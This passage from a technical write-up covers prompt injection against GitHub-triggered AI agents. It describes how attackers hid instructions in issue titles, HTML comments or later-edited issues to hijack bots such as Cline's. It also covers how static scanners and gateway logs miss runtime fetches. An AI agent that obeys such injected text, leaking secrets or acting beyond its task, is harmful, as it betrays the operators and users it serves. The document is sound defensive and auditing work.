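| Use an immutable reference | The approved version | Misses later versions | Little for Git commits; a file store must keep old versions | Commit hashes, file versions |
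| Check a content hash at fetch | Nothing, because the run stops | None, but every edit needs a new approval | 32 bytes for a SHA-256 hash | Any that return identical text each time |
| Exclude whatever was edited after the trigger | Everything except the edited item | Loses the whole item, even after a harmless correction | Only the trigger time | Items with reliable edit times, such as GitHub comments |

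#### Storing the text

A stored copy, or snapshot, is usually the simplest choice for issues. At 20 KB each, 10,000 issues take up only about 200 MB. Privacy may be a greater concern than storage, since the operator still has a copy after the author deletes the original.

GitHub's event contains a new issue's title and body but not the whole discussion, so the harness has to fetch earlier comments itself, and someone may edit them before it does. The event can also differ from what the maintainer read, because it contains the new text if the author edits the issue while the maintainer has the old page open. An approval tool can avoid this by storing the text it displays and applying the approval to that copy.

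The harness can paste the snapshot into the prompt or let the agent fetch it through a tool. In the second case, the text still arrives as a tool result, but the tool needs access only to the stored copy, so the agent doesn't need a GitHub token to read it.

#### Immutable references

Git computes a commit's hash from its contents, so different code gets a different hash. *Codex CLI Triggers* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a workflow in which Codex repairs code that failed its tests. The workflow checks out the failed commit by its hash, so Codex gets the code that failed even if someone has since changed the branch. But Codex may then repair a fault that a newer commit has already fixed.

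Branch names do not give this protection, because a branch always points to its newest commit. Some file stores can keep each version of a file under its own identifier, but the operator has to turn this on and pay to store the old versions.

Pinning software to a fixed version also preserves its flaws. OSV's security advisory *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* describes an earlier flaw in Claude Code Action that could let a pull request expose a workflow's secrets. Operators who had pinned a vulnerable version had to update it themselves, while those who used a moving tag such as `v1` got the fix automatically. However, a moving tag can deliver an attacker's code just as quickly if someone takes over the repository. Operators who pin versions therefore need a routine for reviewing and installing updates.

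#### Content hashes

A content hash is a short fingerprint of a text. The harness computes it at approval and compares it with the text that arrives later:

```
At approval:  approved_hash = SHA256(displayed_text)

At fetch:     text = get_issue(4127)
              if SHA256(text) != approved_hash: stop
              give text to the agent
```

The last line has to pass on the same copy that the harness checked. If the agent fetches the issue again, the text may have changed since the check. The harness must also process the text the same way before computing each hash, since one extra space changes the result. Hashes are a poor fit for web pages with advertisements or a clock, which can change between fetches.

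A hash check also lets the content's author stop the run by making any edit. This is only a nuisance for a triage bot, but if the agent handles security reports, an attacker who can edit a report could delay work on it for as long as they keep editing.

#### Excluding edited text

Exclusion works best for comments, because an agent can often do its task with one comment missing. It works badly for the main text of an issue, because the agent may have nothing to work on without that text.

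A filter based on edit times also misses deletions. Suppose one comment proposes a patch and another warns that it is unsafe. If the author of the warning deletes it after the trigger, the agent sees the unedited proposal without the warning. A snapshot of the discussion would still contain the warning, and a hash of the whole discussion would reveal that something had changed.

#### When the agent needs the current state

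A snapshot ensures that the agent reads what was approved, but the original may have changed by the time the agent acts. If an issue's author adds a crash report after the snapshot, the bot might label the issue as a question, which a person can easily correct. Merging a pull request is riskier, since the branch may contain new code that nobody has reviewed. To prevent this, the agent can include the snapshot's commit hash in its merge request to GitHub's API, which rejects the merge if the branch has changed.

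### A fixed text can still be malicious

All four remedies control which text the agent reads, but none makes it safe. Cline's workflow took the issue title from the event, so nobody could change it after the run began, but Khan's test injection was in the title from the start.

Approval helps only if the person can see what the model will read. Anthropic warns that outsiders can hide instructions in HTML comments or invisible characters, which do not show on an ordinary issue page. A maintainer could read the page and approve a snapshot without noticing that it contains an injection. The action removes several kinds of hidden text, but Anthropic expects people to find new ways around this and recommends reviewing the raw content before Claude processes it. An approval tool should therefore display the exact text that the harness will store or hash, with any invisible characters marked.

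## What an auditor can see before and after a run

An auditor can read the bot's workflow file before a run and, if something goes wrong, use the logs afterward to work out what happened. Delivering content by reference makes the review before a run harder, because the file no longer shows that a stranger's text will reach the model. It can make the later investigation easier, since each fetch can leave a record, but an issue number in a log does not prove what the issue contained.

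### The workflow file as a scanner sees it

A static scanner looks for problems in a file without running it. sisaku-security's check reads the prompt settings of three known agent actions and looks for values that strangers can write. GitHub fills in a value wherever the file has an expression in double braces, so the scanner can tell the two versions of the triage prompt apart (results shortened):

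```
prompt: "Label this issue: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}"
Result: warning, untrusted input in "prompt"

prompt: "Label issue ${{ github.event.issue.number }}.
         Call get_issue to read it."
Result: no warning
```

With the second prompt, the agent fetches the title during the run, so the workflow's YAML file contains nothing for this check to match. Trail of Bits tells auditors to trace the text from the stranger who writes it to the model that receives it, and to mark any fetch made during a run as "not visible in static YAML analysis".

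An auditor can often tell from the prompt that the agent will fetch content. Trail of Bits' quick check looks for GitHub commands such as `gh issue view`. A plain search for those commands would miss a prompt that names `get_issue`, although the auditor following Trail of Bits' instructions is a language model and may recognize the fetch anyway. Missing the fetch can also lead the auditor to underrate other findings, because Trail of Bits rates a setting that lets anyone start the agent as low severity or informational if the auditor finds no route for injected text.

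### Tools, scopes and triggers

A scanner can check the agent's tools and triggers however the text arrives. sisaku-security's *AI Action Excessive Tools Rule* warns when strangers can start a workflow whose agent has a shell or can write files. sisaku-security's *AI Action Unrestricted Trigger Rule* warns when `allowed_non_write_users` is `"*"`. Going by their documentation, the three rules would have given these results for the two bots that researchers hijacked:

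| Check | Cline's bot | Anthropic's triage workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text in the prompt | Warning | No warning |
| Dangerous tools with a public trigger | Warning | No warning |
| Anyone can start the agent | Warning | Warning |

The tools rule misses Anthropic's workflow because it searches for four tool names, including `Bash`, with a comma, space or quotation mark on each side. According to GMO Flatt Security, Anthropic's tool list included `Bash(gh label list)`, where a bracket follows the name. The list also included `mcp__github__update_issue`, which an attacker could have used to publish secrets but which is not one of the four names. The rule also gives no warning when a workflow has no tool list and therefore uses the action's defaults.

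A better scanner would treat every tool that returns strangers' text as if the operator had pasted that text into the prompt. It would then check whether any other tool can publish data or run code, who can start the workflow, which secrets are on the machine and what the token allows.

The file does not always show the token's scope. It lists the permissions of GitHub's automatic token, but it shows a personal access token only as the name of a stored secret. In GitLost, a scanner could have found that name but not the token's access to private repositories. The auditor has to look up such a token's settings separately.

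GitHub builds some of these checks into Agentic Workflows. Before a workflow can run, a compiler turns the team's description into an ordinary workflow file. In strict mode, the compiler rejects write permissions for the agent and wildcards in the list of permitted domains. GitHub notes that these checks do not constrain what happens during the run.

### What each design leaves behind

When the text is included directly in the prompt, the saved prompt contains it, but there is no access record for each object because the agent fetched nothing. When the agent fetches the text instead, the tool server can record who read which object, when, and with which credential.

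If the operator discovers that issue 4127 was malicious, they can easily search the access records for every run that read it. If they discover that run 58 was hijacked, they can list everything it read, which limits how much they have to assume the attacker saw. In an interview with Help Net Security, Vinay Thakker suggests rehearsing an incident in which a support agent reads a poisoned ticket and then, over a week, includes a few other customers' records in its replies to the attacker. Access records would help the company work out which customers to notify.

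However, a log of identifiers may not show what the model read. Cline's suspected attacker renamed the malicious issue within minutes, and Bargury recovered the original title only from a public archive. A saved prompt from Cline's bot would also have contained it. In RyotaK's attack, the attacker edited a trusted user's issue before the agent fetched it. An access log would have accurately shown the agent reading an issue that a trusted user had opened, but that record would have been misleading because the attacker had changed the content.

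GitHub keeps earlier versions of an edited issue, but the issue's author can delete them. Emails are easier to audit because nobody can edit one after it is sent, so a message ID is enough to identify the text for as long as the mailbox keeps the message.

### A minimal record

To reconstruct a fetch, an auditor needs at least the following. The examples continue the case in which a maintainer's label starts the run.

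| Field | Example | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | `acme/widgets`, issue 4127, title and body | Which object the agent read |
| Version or hash | SHA-256 hash of the text given to the model | Whether a copy found later is the same text |
| Credential | The token's ID and permissions, never the token itself | What else the agent could have read |
| Agent | Labelling bot, run 58 | Which run to investigate |
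| Requesting user | The maintainer, with the ID of the label event | Who authorised the run |
| Time | 10:00:40 | Whether the fetch came before or after an edit |
| Resulting actions | Added the label "bug" | What the run changed |

The harness should hash the text in the form the model receives. Before GitHub Agentic Workflows passes text from the triggering event to an agent, it converts HTML tags, strips control characters and cuts off anything beyond 0.5 MB. A hash of the original text would not match a hash of what the agent receives.

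A hash can confirm that a copy is genuine but cannot recover a lost text. It also gives little privacy for very short texts, since anyone with the log can hash likely messages and look for a match. An HMAC with a secret key prevents this guessing.

A component outside the agent should write the record, because a hijacked agent could leave things out. GitHub's *Artifacts*, which describes the files saved after each run, similarly warns that usage figures produced where the agent runs are not enough evidence that a run stopped because it reached its budget.

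Logs can also have gaps without tampering. According to OpenClaw's documentation, its audit queue may drop records when overloaded and is "not a lossless compliance archive". GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification*, still a draft, requires the gateway to keep handling requests when it cannot export its traces. This is sensible for monitoring, but it means that a missing entry does not prove that the agent never read the issue. An operator who needs such proof can have the gateway write the record before the fetch and refuse the fetch if the write fails, although a full disk will then stop the bot.

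### Why logs need both the agent and the user

Under Thakker's rule, an agent always has its own identity, and a request it makes for one person also carries that person's identity. A ticket-triage agent works for the whole business, so it uses only its own identity. When an agent changes infrastructure for an engineer, its requests carry both identities, and both appear in the logs. Thakker rules out letting the agent use the engineer's login, because an investigator could not then tell the agent's actions from the engineer's.

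Suppose 30 engineers use the same agent and it deletes a database. If the log identifies only the agent, an auditor can't tell who asked for the deletion, or whether anyone did. Thakker's proposed policy for coding agents requires logging each command with the task that triggered it, which helps an investigator spot commands unrelated to the task.

Even two names in a log may be too few. In the label flaw that Jha reported, the maintainer's event authorised the run, while a collaborator's later event determined which comments the agent read. A log with one field for the user would have named only the maintainer. Recording the ID of every event that the software relied on would have exposed the mismatch.

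Official guidance is at an early stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), for a possible project on applying existing identity standards to agents. The project would link each action to the agent's identity, link agents to specific users, and track where prompts and input data came from. In the paper, NIST asks the public how organisations can make agents' logs tamper-proof and tie an agent's actions back to a human's authorisation, but sets no requirements. Comments closed on 2 April.

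Hash chaining, a well-known technique, answers part of the first question. Each log entry can include a hash of the previous entry, so altering an old one breaks the chain from that point on. An attacker who controls the whole log could recompute the chain, so the operator also needs to store the latest hash elsewhere periodically. The second question is harder to answer for a bot that strangers can start, since there may be no human authorisation for a particular run, only an operator's earlier decision to let anyone start it.

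### The logs of GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub designed Agentic Workflows to log activity at every boundary between components. It reasons that an agent without secrets can still use its tools in unintended ways, and investigators then need to see the agent's whole path. The firewall logs network destinations, the API proxy logs model requests, and the gateway logs tool calls. Monitoring inside the agent's container also records sensitive actions such as reading environment variables.

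For a bot that fetches issue 4127 through the gateway, these records differ a great deal in what they contain:

| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Saved prompt | The issue number | The issue's text |
| Firewall log | Domains, and whether the firewall allowed each connection | Which issue the agent read |
| Proxy's usage log | Token counts for each model request | The text of the request |
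| Gateway's message log | Time, server, method and the full message, with secrets removed | The user and the credential |
| Usage summary | Tool name, time, message sizes, duration and outcome | The issue number and text |
| Output manifest | The items the output job created or changed | Why the agent requested them |

The firewall log is the least specific record. GitHub's *Debugging Workflows* gives the sample line `TCP_TUNNEL/200 api.github.com:443`, which would be the same for any issue in any repository.

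The gateway's message log is the most useful record because it contains both the request for issue 4127 and the text returned. In the February 2026 version that GitHub's *logger* (2026) documents, log entries have no field for the user or the credential, so an auditor has to get those from the run's other records. Two shorter versions of the log cut each message, one to 10 KB and the other to 512 characters, so an injection near the end of a long issue might be missing from both.

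The usage summary deliberately excludes the content of requests and responses. GitHub's example shows a 200-byte request to read an issue and an 800-byte response, but doesn't identify the issue. The traces required by the gateway specification have the same limitation, since they need only include the server, method, tool and status code.

Other gateways have similar defaults. According to agentgateway's *MCP observability*, the gateway's standard logs omit the arguments and results of tool calls unless an operator adds them. Google Cloud's *Monitor traffic through Agent Gateway* describes log entries with the method, the tool's name and the server that handled the call. An operator who relies on defaults like these may see that the agent called `get_issue` 40 times but not which issues it read.

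Such summaries still help an auditor notice that something is wrong. GitHub's *Auditing Workflows* describes a command that downloads a run's records and reports on its tool calls, network activity and created items. The command can also compare two runs and list new domains and changes in the number of calls. A labelling bot that normally makes one call would stand out if it made 40, but if a hijacked bot read issue 4128 instead of 4127, the totals would look normal.

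### Privacy and evidence

Keeping strangers' text out of prompts helps protect privacy. Many companies send saved prompts to a monitoring service where a large group of staff can read them. If a prompt contains only an email's ID, people who can open the prompt log but not the mailbox can't read the email. The company also has fewer copies to find when a customer asks it to delete the email.

This benefit disappears if the company logs tool results or the model's full input. Because the harness resends the whole context at every step, a log of the model's inputs in a 30-step run could contain 27 copies of an email the agent fetched at step 3.

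OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a monitoring standard still in development, makes recording the model's input optional and warns that this input, which can include tool results, is likely to contain personal data. Apache Airflow, a widely used tool for scheduling data jobs, also makes this recording optional. According to its *Observability (OpenTelemetry tracing)*, Airflow records no message text by default, but once an operator turns on content capture, it exports prompts, answers and tool results without redaction.

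Where logs are stored also matters for agents on GitHub, because anyone who is signed in can normally download the files saved after a run in a public repository. If an agent there can also read a private repository, as in GitLost, a full log of tool results could expose private text even when the agent behaves perfectly.

Without the text the bot read, an investigator may be unable to tell an attack from an ordinary mistake. Suppose the bot labels a serious security report as a question. The hash shows that the issue has changed since the bot read it, but not whether the earlier version contained an injection or was just badly written.

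How much an operator should log depends on the content. For public issues, the operator can log the full text with little harm to privacy, though authors may object if their deleted posts survive in the logs. For a mailbox, the message ID and a keyed hash are usually enough, because the mailbox already has the original. If a sensitive text can change or disappear, the operator can store it separately from the access records, let only investigators open it, and delete it sooner. The operator should keep logs long enough to investigate problems that are discovered late. Cline's unauthorised release came 20 days after the suspicious issue, so a company that deleted its logs after two weeks would no longer have had the records from when the issue appeared.
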